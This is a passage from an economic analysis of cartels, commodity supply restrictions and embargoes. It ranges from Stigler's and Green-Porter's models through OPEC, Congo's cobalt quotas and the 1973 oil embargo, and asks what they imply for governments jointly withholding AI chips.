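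Buyers may hide the discounts they get, or invent discounts to play sellers off against each other. Cartel members therefore have to look for cheating by watching who loses customers, but a seller can also lose customers by chance. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares them to a gambler who suspects a loaded die. A player who expects to lose 15 of 50 rounds but loses 20 may just be unlucky, since a fair die would produce a result at least that bad about 8% of the time. If the player keeps losing at the same rate, that probability falls to about 2% over 100 rounds and practically zero over 1,000.

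A cartel also gets better evidence of cheating when it has many customers. Stigler considered a market with two sellers in which 95% of customers normally stay with their supplier. He calculated that a cheat could raise its sales by about 7% without arousing suspicion if there were 20 buyers, but by only 1.5% if there were 400.

On this theory, a price cartel in AI chips would be hard to police, because five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. However, there is little evidence that large buyers break cartels. In the 1990s, cartels sold citric acid to Coca-Cola and Procter & Gamble and vitamins to Kellogg. Levenstein and Suslow found that such customers rarely tried to break up the cartels. Some may have accepted a high price because their smaller competitors were paying an even higher one.

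Stigler thought the best way to prevent cheating on an agreement was probably to fix each member's share of the market and make anyone who exceeded it hand back the gain. This leaves obvious traces in the sales records, which is dangerous for an illegal cartel but not for governments that withhold supplies openly.

### Price wars as part of the agreement

A cartel may be working as its members intended even if its prices keep collapsing. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that cannot see each other's output. They see only the market price, which falls when a firm overproduces or when demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time before restricting output again.

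Suppose the agreement earns each member an extra $10 million a month, and a low price sets off a six-month price war. The chance of a low price is 5% a month if everyone complies and 25% if somebody cheats. A war costs each member about $46 million, allowing for the chance that another war would have started in those months anyway. Cheating for a month raises the chance of a war by 20 percentage points, so it costs the cheater about $9 million on average. If cheating brings in only $4 million that month, nobody cheats, but a price war still breaks out after an average of 20 months of cooperation.

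Members of such a cartel know that weak demand caused the fall in price. They still have to fight the price war, because if low prices went unpunished, members could safely overproduce. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a cartel has broken down and re-formed or has only carried out its threat.

### What brings real cartels down

In theory, then, cartels can either last or fail. To find out which is more common, Levenstein and Suslow gathered the results of earlier research. Some studies covered dozens or hundreds of cartels, including some that antitrust authorities had prosecuted and some that were legal in their time. The two economists also compared detailed case studies of 19 industries, which they chose for the quality of the research.

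The average cartel in the large samples lasted about five years, but few lasted close to five years. Many broke up within a year, while 12% to 37%, depending on the sample, lasted ten years or more. In the 19 case-study industries, the median was six years and the mean was 14, because a few cartels lasted extremely long. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted about a century before its first breakdown.

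None of these samples is random. Prosecutors choose which cartels to pursue, and historians choose those that left good records and an interesting story. The samples leave out cartels that nobody caught and most attempts that failed within weeks, which probably makes cartels look more durable than they are. Some cartels also existed formally for years with little effect on prices. Counting cartels takes judgement too. Copper producers had five spells of collusion that began between 1888 and 1968 and lasted two, four, six, four and 19 years. A researcher could see these as five failures or as one group slowly learning to cooperate.

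The case studies cover 50 separate periods of collusion. They do not always give the reason a cartel ended, but where they do, cheating was the least common of the main causes.

| Main cause of breakdown | Share of periods of collusion |
|---|---|
| Entry by outsiders | Just over a third |
| Failure to agree on terms | About a quarter |
| World wars | 15% |
| Legal action | A little over 10% |
| Cheating | Under 10% |

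In the larger samples, conflict among members looks more important, accounting for between 24% and 59% of breakdowns. But those studies count secret cheating and open disagreement together, and the two can be hard to separate. For example, Levenstein and Suslow write in their survey that a cartel in aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, which lasted from January to November 1990, collapsed because a major producer refused to help raise prices. In a later study, they classify it as a case of cheating.

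New competitors can destroy a cartel quickly. China's share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the vitamin makers abandoned their agreement in 1994. More often, the threat from competitors grows with time, as high prices give outsiders a reason to build factories. But bargaining within the cartel can get easier with time, because members learn what the others will accept.

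The number of members matters less than the formula for *δ* implies. In one American sample, 64% of cartels with more than ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 52% of smaller ones. Large cartels often had a trade association to organise them. Very small groups may be able to keep prices high without an explicit agreement, and so may not appear in the records.

Levenstein and Suslow left out cartels run by states, such as OPEC, because governments also want political influence and have other ways to enforce an agreement. Their figures show which problems governments are likely to face when they withhold supplies together, but are a poor guide to how long those governments will cooperate.

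### Compensation and punishment

The later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), looks at how cartels manage their members, using 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had caught since 1990. These cartels lasted 8.1 years on average. Most ended because of antitrust action, so Levenstein and Suslow separated the cartels that investigators broke up from those that fell apart by themselves. They counted a cartel as falling apart by itself if a member turned it in voluntarily, since that member had decided that leaving was worth more than staying.

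A third of the cartels had agreed in advance how to compensate members who sold less than their share. In the vitamin A cartel, a company that had sold more than its share by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others. This reduced the gain from overselling, and nobody had to calculate lost profits. At any given age, cartels with a compensation scheme had 0.14 times the risk of collapse of cartels without one. For cartels that used a trade association to run the agreement, the figure was 0.22.

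Almost every cartel could threaten to retaliate against a member, but only 19% actually punished one. Those that did, for example with a price war, had about four times the usual risk of breaking up. This higher risk is hard to reconcile with the idea that price wars keep cartels together. Levenstein and Suslow think that punishment often arose from a deeper dispute over the terms and did not settle it.

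These results depend on only 32 breakups and do not prove that compensation makes a cartel last. Members who trust each other may be more willing to set up a compensation scheme. The data also show only whether a cartel ever had a scheme, and a cartel that lasts ten years has more time to create one than a cartel that lasts two. That bias should also make punishment look helpful, yet the cartels that punished broke up sooner.

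Patience does seem to help cartels last. A cartel with a member that earned too little to cover its interest payments had more than three times the risk of falling apart. Market interest rates made no clear difference in the sample of 81 cartels, but *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) found that cartels prosecuted in the United States between 1961 and 2013 were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high.

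### When the aim is political

Members of a price cartel earn more on what they still sell, but governments that deny chips to a rival lose sales without that reward. The benefit, such as a weaker rival army, reaches every country that fears the rival, including any that kept selling. A price war is also a poor way to punish a defector, since it would require resuming sales and so give the target what the agreement was meant to deny it.

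Suppose each holder values success at 10 and loses 5 by withholding. If the holders are competing suppliers, assume that the target can get all it needs from any one of them. A holder that withholds then gains a net 5 if all the others withhold and loses 5 if even one does not. A holder that sells as usual gets 0. Withholding is therefore worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that every other holder will withhold.

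Game theorists call this an *assurance problem*. Each supplier wants to keep the agreement if all the others do, but it has to trust that they all will. In a group of ten, if each of the other nine is 93% likely to comply, independently of the rest, the chance that all nine comply is only about 50%.

The problem is worse if the only remaining seller can charge the target a very high price. In this example, once that seller's extra profit exceeds 5, selling is the better choice whatever the others do. The holders then face the same temptation to break the agreement as members of a price cartel, but without the higher profits that cartel members earn by staying loyal.

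Suppliers at successive stages of the chain face a different problem, because any one of them can stop it by refusing to sell. Each wants the chain to stop but would rather another supplier lost the sales. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses this kind of situation, in which one volunteer can provide a benefit for the whole group and everyone loses if nobody volunteers.

Keep the same benefit of 10 and cost of 5, and suppose each of *n* holders leaves the job to the others with probability *x*. A holder that acts gets 5 for certain. A holder that waits gets 10 unless all the others wait too, so on average it gets 10(1 − *x*^(*n*−1)). If one choice were better than the other, everyone would make it, so in a balanced outcome the two must be equal:

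5 = 10(1 − *x*^(*n*−1)), which gives *x* = (1/2)^(1/(*n*−1)).

If each of *n* holders independently waits with probability *x*, the chance that nobody acts is *x*^*n*. With two holders, each waits half the time, so the chance is 25%. With four, each waits 79% of the time, and the chance rises to about 40%.

| Number of holders | Reliability needed from each other competing supplier | Chance that no successive supplier acts |
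|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 71% | 35% |
| 4 | 79% | 40% |
| 10 | 93% | 46% |

Adding another supplier to the chain thus makes failure more likely, even though that supplier could also stop the chain. The economist Mancur Olson reached a similar conclusion about groups in general in 1965, in a passage that *Let George Do It* quotes. He argued that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of providing what would benefit all its members.

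Real people do not follow the formula closely. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had people play the game once in groups of three to about 100. A higher cost reduced willingness to volunteer only in the smallest groups, and willingness did not fall steadily as groups grew. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) finds that a larger group can be more likely to succeed if the cost of volunteering starts low enough and falls steeply as more people volunteer. The cost of facing retaliation might fall in this way, since a target may find it harder to punish five countries than one.

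Governments can talk before they decide, so they need not leave the outcome to chance. They could agree that one country will withhold while the others keep supplying. But each would prefer another country to do it, and so has a reason to exaggerate its own difficulties. If the target can work around a single missing step, suppliers of several successive steps have to withhold, and they then also face an assurance problem.

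### Unequal stakes

Suppliers rarely face the same costs and benefits. A country whose companies sell a lot to the target, as Dutch and Japanese toolmakers have done in China, loses more by withholding than one whose companies sell little. Suppose three competing suppliers each value success at 10, but withholding costs them 2, 5 and 12. The first will join if it sees at least a 20% chance that both the others will comply, and the second needs at least a 50% chance. The third will refuse even if it is certain the others will comply, because withholding costs it more than success is worth.

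The target can influence these costs by threatening to retaliate. If the agreement works only when every competing supplier withholds, the target need only punish the one closest to leaving, perhaps by cutting off a raw material or closing its market to that country's exports. It can also offer to reward a country that keeps selling.

Governments may also disagree about the threat. One that expects a war with the target may value denial at 10, while a more distant country values it at 3 and would refuse to bear a cost of 5. Sharing intelligence can narrow the gap, but allies know that a government that wants them to join has an interest in exaggerating the danger.

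Companies' interests also differ from their governments'. A chipmaker that withholds chips loses sales, while the security benefit goes to the whole country, so few companies would withhold voluntarily for a political aim. Export licences and fines bring these interests closer together, but companies can still lobby for looser rules.

An election can change all these calculations, which is a particular problem for long-term denial. If three governments each independently have a 90% chance of staying committed from one year to the next, the chance that all three are still committed is 73% after one year and 21% after five.

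### Persuading reluctant holders

In the example with costs of 2, 5 and 12, the agreement is still worth having because its total benefits of 30 exceed its total cost of 19. The first two holders could pay the third a little over 2 to join and still keep most of their net gain. Economists call such transfers *side payments*. Governments could make them by buying the goods that a member can no longer sell, subsidising its industry or giving it better access to their own markets.

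Deciding how much to pay is the hard part. The vitamin makers could compare each company's sales with its quota, but governments would have to estimate how much a company would have sold to the target without the ban. The country receiving the money has a strong incentive to overestimate. The paying countries must also agree on how to divide the bill.

A dominant member can instead penalize selling. The competing suppliers described earlier each value success at 10 and lose 5 by withholding. If the dominant member imposes a penalty of 3 on anyone who sells, a supplier needs only a 20% chance that all the others will comply, down from 50%. With a penalty above 5, it will withhold whatever it expects the others to do. The United States can apply this kind of pressure to foreign companies through its foreign direct product rule.

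However, an enforcer may be hard to control. Levenstein and Suslow note that a large firm can help hold a cartel together, but that smaller members may be unable to discipline that firm if it breaks the rules. An enforcer that exempts its own companies, or uses its power to win them business, also gives the other members a reason to depend on it less.

A leader can also encourage others to join by going first and accepting a visible loss. Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), a study of international sanctions, argues that other countries are more likely to join when the leading country bears significant costs itself. The sacrifice makes the leader's commitment believable, because a government that planned to back out would be unlikely to give up valuable trade first. This gives competing suppliers some of the trust they need to solve an assurance problem.

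When suppliers provide successive steps in a production chain, going first can instead discourage the others from following. Once one country has stopped the chain, the others can keep their own sales and still benefit. This does no harm while the target has no way around the missing step. If the target finds one, the first country will have given up sales for a denial that no longer works, and it will still have to persuade the others to act.

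## Which commodity producers have managed to restrict supply?

When the price of oil quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, politicians in Washington began to fear that countries selling copper, bauxite or manganese would copy the oil exporters. The economist C. Fred Bergsten had warned of this in the summer of 1973, in an article called "The Threat from the Third World". *Stockpiling strategies and cartel prices* notes that the article listed cartels in bananas, bauxite, coffee, copper, iron ore and mercury, as well as oil. In passages that The New York Review of Books quoted in 1974, Bergsten described the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) as a "prototype" and expected CIPEC, the copper exporters' group, to become a household word too.

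The political scientist Stephen Krasner replied that year in "Oil Is the Exception", which argued that oil suited a cartel far better than other commodities did. Landsberg (1974), in *Assessing the Materials Threat*, gave the US Congress several reasons to agree. A country that withholds its main export loses the income, and Chile and Zambia got about 80% of their foreign currency from copper. Buyers of metals could also put off purchases, recycle or switch materials. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, made up less than 10% of the cost of an aluminium ingot, so even a steep price rise would do little damage. That small share reassured buyers, but a small share of costs also makes it easier for suppliers to raise the price, as with South Korea's chipmaking chemicals.

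### What producers stood to gain

*Gains to Producers from the Cartelization of Exhaustible Resources* (Pindyck, 1976; journal version 1978) addresses the dispute by calculating how much producers gain from forming a cartel. It treats each cartel as a monopolist that knows how much ore or oil it has left and supplies the part of world demand that outside producers do not meet. Demand and outside supply both adjust slowly in the model, which favours a high price in the first few years.

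The alternative is competition, in which no producer can set the price but each can still save its oil or ore for later. If *P* is the price, *C* the cost of extraction and *δ* the yearly interest rate used to discount future profits, the competitive price rises each year by about *δ*(*P* − *C*). If it rose more slowly, producers would earn more by selling now and investing the money. Pindyck compared the total discounted profits over several decades in the two cases.

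| Commodity | Cartel's share of non-communist output | Extra profit at a 5% discount rate | Extra profit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil (OPEC) | About two thirds | 54% | 94% |
| Bauxite (International Bauxite Association) | 74% | 63% | 395% |
| Copper (CIPEC) | 32% | 8% | 31% |

Copper did badly mainly because CIPEC controlled only a third of output, but also because of scrap. The model starts with 120 million tonnes of copper already in pipes, wires and machines, about 16 years' worth of demand, and scrap dealers sell more as soon as the price rises. At the 5% discount rate, a copper cartel following the best long-run plan would earn 9% less in its first five years than competing producers would.

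Bauxite producers could raise their price a long way, but above about $15.60 a tonne, aluminium makers would find it cheaper to use ordinary clay. The best cartel price was therefore around $13, at least twice the competitive price. The 395% gain looks large because competing producers in the model sell at barely more than cost and so have little profit to begin with. In dollars, the gains at the 10% rate were $3–4 billion each for bauxite and copper, and over $500 billion for oil.

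All these figures assume that members never cheat or quarrel over shares, so they measure how much members could have gained from a cartel but not whether they could have run one.

### Rubber, copper, bauxite and tin

Britain had tried something similar with rubber in the 1920s. After prices slumped, the Stevenson scheme of November 1922 restricted exports from British Malaya and Ceylon. At the time, British territories grew roughly 70% of the world's rubber. The price rose from under 20 US cents a pound in 1922 to more than $1.20 in July 1925. But the Dutch East Indies had refused to join, and smallholders there already had large areas of young trees they could start tapping. American tyre makers reclaimed old rubber, and Firestone started plantations in Liberia. By 1927 the British share had fallen to little more than half, and Britain ended the scheme in November 1928, when the price was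 back below 20 cents.

A second rubber agreement, in 1934, included the Dutch and covered nearly all exports. It also limited new planting, the main way growers had undermined the first scheme. The price recovered to several times its 1932 low, helped by the end of the Depression, and the agreement held until Japan invaded south-east Asia.

Chile, Peru, Zambia and Zaire founded CIPEC, a group of copper exporters, in 1967 but did not try to restrict supply until late 1974, when the price of copper had already fallen by more than half from its April peak. They agreed to cut exports by 10% and later by 15%. The price stayed low because a recession was reducing demand faster than four countries with a third of the market could reduce supply. The cuts lapsed in 1976. Chile, which had rich ore and low costs, preferred to expand production. CIPEC lasted until 1988 but was little more than a forum.

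Bauxite exporters did better, although they never agreed on output quotas. In 1974 Jamaica imposed a levy tied to the price of aluminium, which raised its bauxite revenue about sevenfold, and several other members of the new International Bauxite Association copied it. By 1976 bauxite sold for close to the price Pindyck had calculated as ideal for a cartel, and he expected the association to be able to hold that price for decades. But Australia, the association's largest producer, did not impose a similar levy, and aluminium companies moved their purchases to Australia, Guinea and Brazil. Jamaica's output fell from about 15 million tonnes in 1974 to 6 million in 1985, while Australia's rose from 20 million to 32 million. The association dissolved in 1994.

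Tin had the longest-lived agreement of the four. From 1956 the International Tin Council, whose members included both consuming and producing countries, kept the price within an agreed range. Its manager bought tin for a *buffer stock* when the price was low and sold it when the price was high, and producers limited exports if buying was not enough. Producing members at first mined about nine tenths of the non-communist world's tin. In the early 1980s the council defended a high price while aluminium and plastic replaced tin in cans and packaging. Brazil, which was not a member, more than tripled its output in four years. The producing members' share fell below two thirds, and the manager borrowed heavily to keep buying. On 24 October 1985 the council ran out of money, leaving debts of around £900 million. The London Metal Exchange stopped trading tin, and the price roughly halved.

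### OPEC and its swing producer

OPEC was founded in 1960, but its members gained control of their own output only in the 1970s and first assigned quotas in 1982. By then they had already pushed prices too high. In Pindyck's model, the best price for OPEC in 1980 was about $10 a barrel, in 1975 dollars. After the Iranian revolution, the actual price was more than twice that. Consumers burned less oil, new fields in the North Sea and Alaska came into production, and OPEC's output fell by about half between 1979 and 1985.

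Saudi Arabia absorbed most of the fall in OPEC output after 1981. It acted as a *swing producer*, a supplier that adjusts its own output to keep the price steady. Saudi production dropped from about 10 million barrels a day to less than 3 million in the summer of 1985, and the country's oil revenue fell from over $100 billion a year to under $30 billion. Other members exceeded their quotas. Late in 1985 Saudi Arabia gave up and raised output, and by the following summer the price had fallen from about $27 a barrel to near $10.

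Does OPEC itself restrain anyone, then, or does Saudi Arabia do it alone? Colgan (2013), in *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that OPEC has had little or no effect on its members' output since quotas began. If OPEC were a cartel, Colgan reasons, four things should be true:

- Countries that join should slow their production.
- Members should usually stay within their quotas.
- Output should change when quotas change.
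- Members should extract their oil more slowly than comparable countries outside.

OPEC fails all four tests. For the first, Colgan set each country's output to 100 in the year it joined, and found that average output grew almost as fast in the five years after joining as in the five years before. Ecuador left in 1992 and came back in 2007, and leaving made no visible difference to its production. Cheating on quotas is common, but Colgan thinks the quotas are a bigger problem. Members set them by consensus, so any country can veto a limit that would hurt it. In Colgan's words, OPEC "sets easy goals and fails to meet even those". Members keep up the appearance of a cartel because it brings them prestige, and they host more foreign ambassadors than similar countries.

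Colgan accepts that Saudi Arabia probably has market power of its own. In a critique for the Council on Foreign Relations, Michael Levi considers the fourth test the most interesting because a country can also hold back oil by investing less in new wells, which quotas do not measure.

Economists had also looked for a cartel in another way, with mixed results. Smith's *Inscrutable OPEC?* showed that standard statistical tests can rarely distinguish collusion from competition with the available data on costs and demand. A different test, of how often one member's output increase offsets another's decrease, found strong evidence of cooperation. Colgan objects that studies of how members' outputs move together cannot show that members pump less than they would without OPEC. But Colgan's own tests rely on only about a dozen countries, so their failure to detect restraint is weak evidence that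 none exists.

Recent events suggest that quotas can hold back at least some members. In 2016 OPEC joined with Russia and other exporters to form OPEC+, which by 2025 pumped half the world's oil. Three rounds of cuts in 2022 and 2023 nominally removed 5.85 million barrels a day, more than 5% of world demand. The United Arab Emirates had invested heavily in new capacity. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE's Opec exit signals a decisive move toward production flexibility* (2026), it could pump about 4 million barrels a day, and past quotas had left more than a million barrels a day unused. The schedule reproduced in Rigzone's *OPEC+ Reaffirms Decision to Pause Production Hikes* (2025) puts its quota for early 2026 at 3.41 million, so by then the gap was nearer 0.6 million, which still looks like real restraint.

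### OPEC+ in 2025 and 2026

OPEC+ began to restore production in April 2025, partly to win back market share from outsiders. CursDeGuvernare's *OPEC+ a decis să întrerupă seria de creșteri de producție* (2025) reports that by late November Brent crude, the international benchmark, was close to $63 a barrel, down 15% since January. Members also promised to make up for everything they had overproduced since January 2024, which amounts to admitting that they had broken their quotas. Among the private cartels described earlier, those with such compensation schemes tended to last longer, but this scheme relies on the members that overproduced to cut their own output later.

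The United States and Israel then attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and tankers could no longer pass freely through the Strait of Hormuz. OPEC's production fell by 7.88 million barrels a day in March, or 27%, according to Gulf News' *5 reasons why UAE's exit from OPEC, OPEC+ is big* (2026). The war cut output by more than all three rounds of voluntary cuts combined. Brent reached almost $118 at the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026), and stood at about $91 four weeks later.

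On 1 May the UAE left both OPEC and OPEC+ without first discussing it with Saudi Arabia. Qatar had left OPEC in 2019, and Angola had left in 2024 over a dispute about its quota. The UAE was a much greater loss. Saul Kavonic, an energy analyst quoted in Khaleej Times, estimates that OPEC lost about 15% of its capacity and one of its most compliant members. OPEC's share of world crude production could fall from 35% to 31%, according to US government figures in Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026).

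The seven countries that now set monthly targets finished reversing one of the cuts, of 1.65 million barrels a day, in September 2026. Another cut, of about 2 million barrels a day, applies to most members until the end of the year. Neither the increase nor the remaining cut makes much difference at present, because most Gulf members cannot export enough to reach their targets.

OPEC+ members' next dispute is over how to share the market once the war ends. The group hired consultants to measure how much each country can produce, as a basis for its 2027 quota. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبك بلس» يعتمد نتائج مراجعة القدرات الإنتاجية مرجعاً لخطوط الأساس في 2027* (2026) reports that Iraq rejects the consultants' figure for it, 4.92 million barrels a day, as too low. On 29 November ministers put off the decision on output until June 2027. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping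 cost concerns* (2026) reports that some countries have until March to argue their case with the consultants. Tying quotas to capacity rewards members for building wells that they are then supposed to leave unused under the agreement.

### Congo's cobalt

The Democratic Republic of Congo mined 74.5% of the world's cobalt, a battery metal, in 2024. It can therefore restrict supply without another government's agreement, though it has to control the mining companies. It banned exports in February 2025, when the price was about $21,000 a tonne, the lowest in nine years. In October it replaced the ban with quotas of 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027. According to S&P Global's *Congo's export quotas squeeze cobalt supply as Indonesia's ramps up* (2025), each year's quota is less than half of what the country produced in 2024.

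At first this worked very well. Cobalt metal started 2026 at $56,414 a tonne, according to Investing News Network's *DRC Reinstates Export Ban to Boost Cobalt Prices* (2026). The price had risen by around 170%, while the price formula for supply cuts, with the same illustrative short-run elasticities as before, predicts a rise of about 110% for a cut of this size. But the price then dropped from about $55,900 in June to $33,500 in November, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), and on 30 November Congo banned exports again. The regulator blames weak demand, growing stocks and speculation, and plans to review the ban after four months.

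Congo's own rules contributed to the fall. The regulator told miners that they would lose any quota they had not used by the end of June, so they rushed to ship. Shanghai Metals Market's *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026) found that almost half of the second quarter's exports left in June.

The larger difficulty is that Congo restricts exports but not mining. Miners keep producing cobalt because it comes out of the ground with copper, which they still want to sell. Semafor's *DR Congo's cobalt quotas force miners to stockpile, pivot, or pause* (2026) reports that Glencore cut its cobalt output by 39% in early 2026, but that CMOC, the biggest producer, planned to mine up to 120,000 tonnes with an export quota of 31,200. MiningMX's *Congo to claw back unused cobalt quotas* (2026) cites an estimate that miners in Congo have stockpiled over 200,000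 tonnes since 2024, equal to two years of quotas. Buyers know that this metal will eventually reach the market.

Buyers also have alternatives. Indonesia's cobalt output could grow from about 38,000 tonnes in 2025 to 67,000 in 2027, although much of that growth comes from nickel projects that companies would have built anyway. Battery makers can also switch to cobalt-free designs. The Cobalt Institute, an industry body, warns that demand could collapse by 2027 if Congo restricts supply too much, according to Benin Web TV's *RDC : les quotas congolais maintiennent le marché du cobalt sous tension* (2026).

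Congo was well ahead financially in spring 2026 but probably close to breaking even by November, with a large unsold stock of cobalt. It exported 61,441 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, about 42% of the amount in the same period of 2024, according to figures from MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026). To earn as much as it would by selling the 2024 quantity at the early 2025 price, it needs a price about 2.4 times as high. The price of cobalt hydroxide, its main cobalt export, had more than quadrupled by April 2026 but then fell by almost half.

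### Why some restrictions lasted

| Case | Years of restriction | Share of supply | Effect on price | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber, Stevenson scheme | 1922–1928 | About 70% at first | Rose more than sixfold, then fell back | Dutch growers outside the scheme |
| Rubber, second agreement | 1934 to the early 1940s | Nearly all exports | Several times the 1932 low, partly from recovery | War |
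| Tin | 1956–1985 | About 90%, later under two thirds | Held up until it halved in the collapse | Brazil, substitutes, borrowed money |
| Copper (CIPEC) | 1974–1976 | 32% | No visible rise | Small share, recession, Chile's wish to expand |
| Bauxite | From 1974, fading in the 1980s | 74% | At least twice Pindyck's competitive price | Buyers moved to Australia, Guinea and Brazil |
| Oil (OPEC) | 1982 to now | 31% of crude without the UAE | Disputed | Cheating, outside supply, departures |
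| Cobalt (Congo) | 2025 to now | About 75% | Up about 170%, then down 40% | Stockpiles, weak demand, Indonesia |

The first rubber scheme and the tin agreement both started with a larger share of their market than OPEC has ever had, but they failed because outsiders could expand production within a few years. The two rubber schemes make the best comparison, since they covered the same crop only six years apart. The second held because it included the Dutch and limited planting.

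Restricting supply also costs money, so producers need a way to pay for it. Saudi Arabia could live on its financial reserves for four years while it gave up most of its oil sales. The copper exporters could not have done so for even one year, and the tin council borrowed to restrict supply. In Congo, the mining companies bear much of the cost by holding unsold cobalt, which is easier while revenue from copper pays for the mines.

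Krasner correctly predicted that no other raw-material group of the 1970s would match OPEC. OPEC's long life is harder to interpret, though, because it may have survived partly by seldom asking much of its members. When it did ask for more, a few Gulf states with spare capacity made most of the sacrifice. Saudi Arabia refused to keep bearing the others' share in 1985, and the UAE left in 2026.

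## Have embargoes won political concessions?

The commodity groups wanted a higher price, so they succeeded when buyers paid it. An embargo succeeds only if its target changes a policy, which is a greater demand. The holders must then pass all four tests of success in turn, from keeping the agreement to winning the concession. Even with a 60% chance of passing each test after passing the ones before it, they would pass all four only 13% of the time.

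### Cotton, 1861–62

When the Southern states left the United States in 1860–61, they grew about four fifths of the cotton that British mills used. Leaders of the new Confederacy expected a shortage to force Britain to recognise their independence, and perhaps to break the Union navy's blockade of their ports. In the summer of 1861 Southern planters and merchants stopped exporting cotton.

No law required Confederate cotton holders to withhold their crop. Civil War Months' *King Cotton and Confederate Diplomacy* (2021) reports that the Confederate Congress never approved an export ban and that President Jefferson Davis opposed one, although American Heritage credits Davis with starting the embargo. Leiner's *Rebelling Against the King* reports that newspapers from Richmond to New Orleans attacked the policy, as did some of Davis's advisers. Most holders still withheld their cotton, and very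 little of the 1861 crop reached Europe.

But Britain had plenty of cotton in storage. The 1860 crop was huge, and Civil Discourse's *"Wrap the World In Fire," Part III* finds that the surplus helped the mills until late 1862. By the time Davis lifted the embargo, the Union navy was blocking the ports, as Essential Civil War Curriculum notes. So the Confederacy could no longer promise to restore supply.

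The mills eventually suffered, and the hardship in Lancashire was severe. Macmillan's *International Diplomacy* puts the number of unemployed British workers in 1862 at 2 million, which seems too high because cotton mills employed fewer than half a million people. The American price of cotton rose from 10 cents a pound in 1860 to $1.89 in 1863–64, according to Mississippi History Now's *Cotton and the Civil War*, though wartime inflation explains part of the rise. Britain bought more cotton from India, Egypt and Brazil.

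The British government leaned towards recognising the Confederacy in 1862 but never did, because that would probably have meant war with the Union. It did give the Confederacy the status of a "belligerent", which allowed it to buy goods and build ships in European ports. But it did so in May 1861, before the embargo could have hurt anyone. So the embargo passed the first test and, with the Union navy's help, the second and third, but failed the fourth. It also cost the Confederacy months of export income while the blockade was still weak. By March 1863 the Confederacy was trying to borrow £3 million in Europe against cotton that it could no longer ship freely.

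### Oil, 1973–74

Alongside the embargo on the United States and the Netherlands, most Arab oil producers planned to cut their general output by a further 5% each month. They planned to continue until other countries made Israel return the land it had taken in 1967 and respect Palestinian rights.

The Arab oil embargo on named countries achieved very little because oil companies rerouted their cargoes. *The Power of Oil* (Licklider, 1988) found that the Netherlands lost no more of its supply than its neighbours did. Britain was on the Arab list of friendly countries, which in theory could buy all the oil they wanted. It objected to the rerouting, which spread the shortage evenly over friends and enemies.

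The general output cut reduced world oil supply by roughly 7% at its deepest. With the illustrative short-run elasticities used earlier, a cut of that size would raise the price by about 16%, but the official price rose from about $3 a barrel to $11.65. The Gulf members of OPEC had already raised it by 70% on 16 October, the day before the Arab producers agreed on any cuts. Buyers then panicked because they didn't know how much oil would be available the following month. Their buying drove up market prices, and OPEC raised the official price to match. That fear probably raised the price more than the lost supply did.

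Licklider traced the policies of five governments towards the Arab–Israeli conflict from 1967 to 1982, using published accounts and interviews with officials.

| Country | How Arab producers treated it | What its government did during the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Embargoed | Signed a European statement calling for Israeli withdrawal and respect for Palestinian rights |
| Japan | "Nonfriendly", then friendly from 25 December | Threatened to "reconsider" its policy towards Israel; promised Middle Eastern countries up to $3.3 billion in aid |
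| Canada | Embargoed at first, then neutral | Abstained on a UN resolution on the Palestinians that it had opposed a year earlier |
| Britain | Friendly | Kept its policy; refused to let the US use its bases to resupply Israel |
| United States | Embargoed | Kept its policy; negotiated troop withdrawals between Israel and its neighbours |

These concessions were small. The Dutch foreign minister had recommended almost the same position in 1972, and signing the statement did not end the embargo. The Arab producers had asked Japan to break off diplomatic and economic relations with Israel, give them military aid and pressure Washington. Japan did almost none of this, but the producers still reclassified it as friendly. Licklider thinks only the refusal of bases by Britain and other European countries may have been more than verbal. The producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March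 1974, when Israel still held most of the land.

Some observers at the time believed the embargo had changed American policy. Licklider disagrees, because Washington had settled on a negotiated exchange of land for peace long before 1973 and because Henry Kissinger, who ran the negotiations, worried more about the Soviet Union than about oil. Officials have a reason to deny being coerced, so interviews with them are weak evidence on their own. But the producers' main demands were public, and nobody met them.

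All five governments later spoke more favourably of the Palestinians, but Dutch, Canadian and American officials hardly mentioned fear of another cut-off as a reason. Arab countries had become rich customers whom no exporter wanted to offend, so the price rise seems to have given them more influence than the embargo did. The price rise also made withholding oil profitable for the producers. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *The Oil Weapon* warns that the profit would not last, because importers would pay heavily to reduce their dependence on oil.

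Licklider also asks why such a frightening threat changed governments' policies so little. The leaders who had made the existing policies stayed in office, and no major party attacked them for failing to cope. Businesses pressed for a more pro-Arab line but had little effect. Public pressure from abroad also tends to turn a dispute into a question of national independence, which makes giving in more politically damaging. The targets were often unsure what the producers wanted, and Canada could not find out for at least a month whether it was on the embargo list.

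Oil producers would probably find coercion even harder today, because the market is larger and more integrated than it was. Hughes and Long, in *Is there an oil weapon?*, regard the United States, not the producers, as the dominant force in it. They also divide the market into segments such as production, transport and refining, and argue that each offers different opportunities for coercion. The 2026 war supports this distinction, since the disruption of one shipping route removed more oil from the market than OPEC+'s recent cuts had. But the United States, despite its dominance, did not keep that route open.

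### Grain, 1980–81

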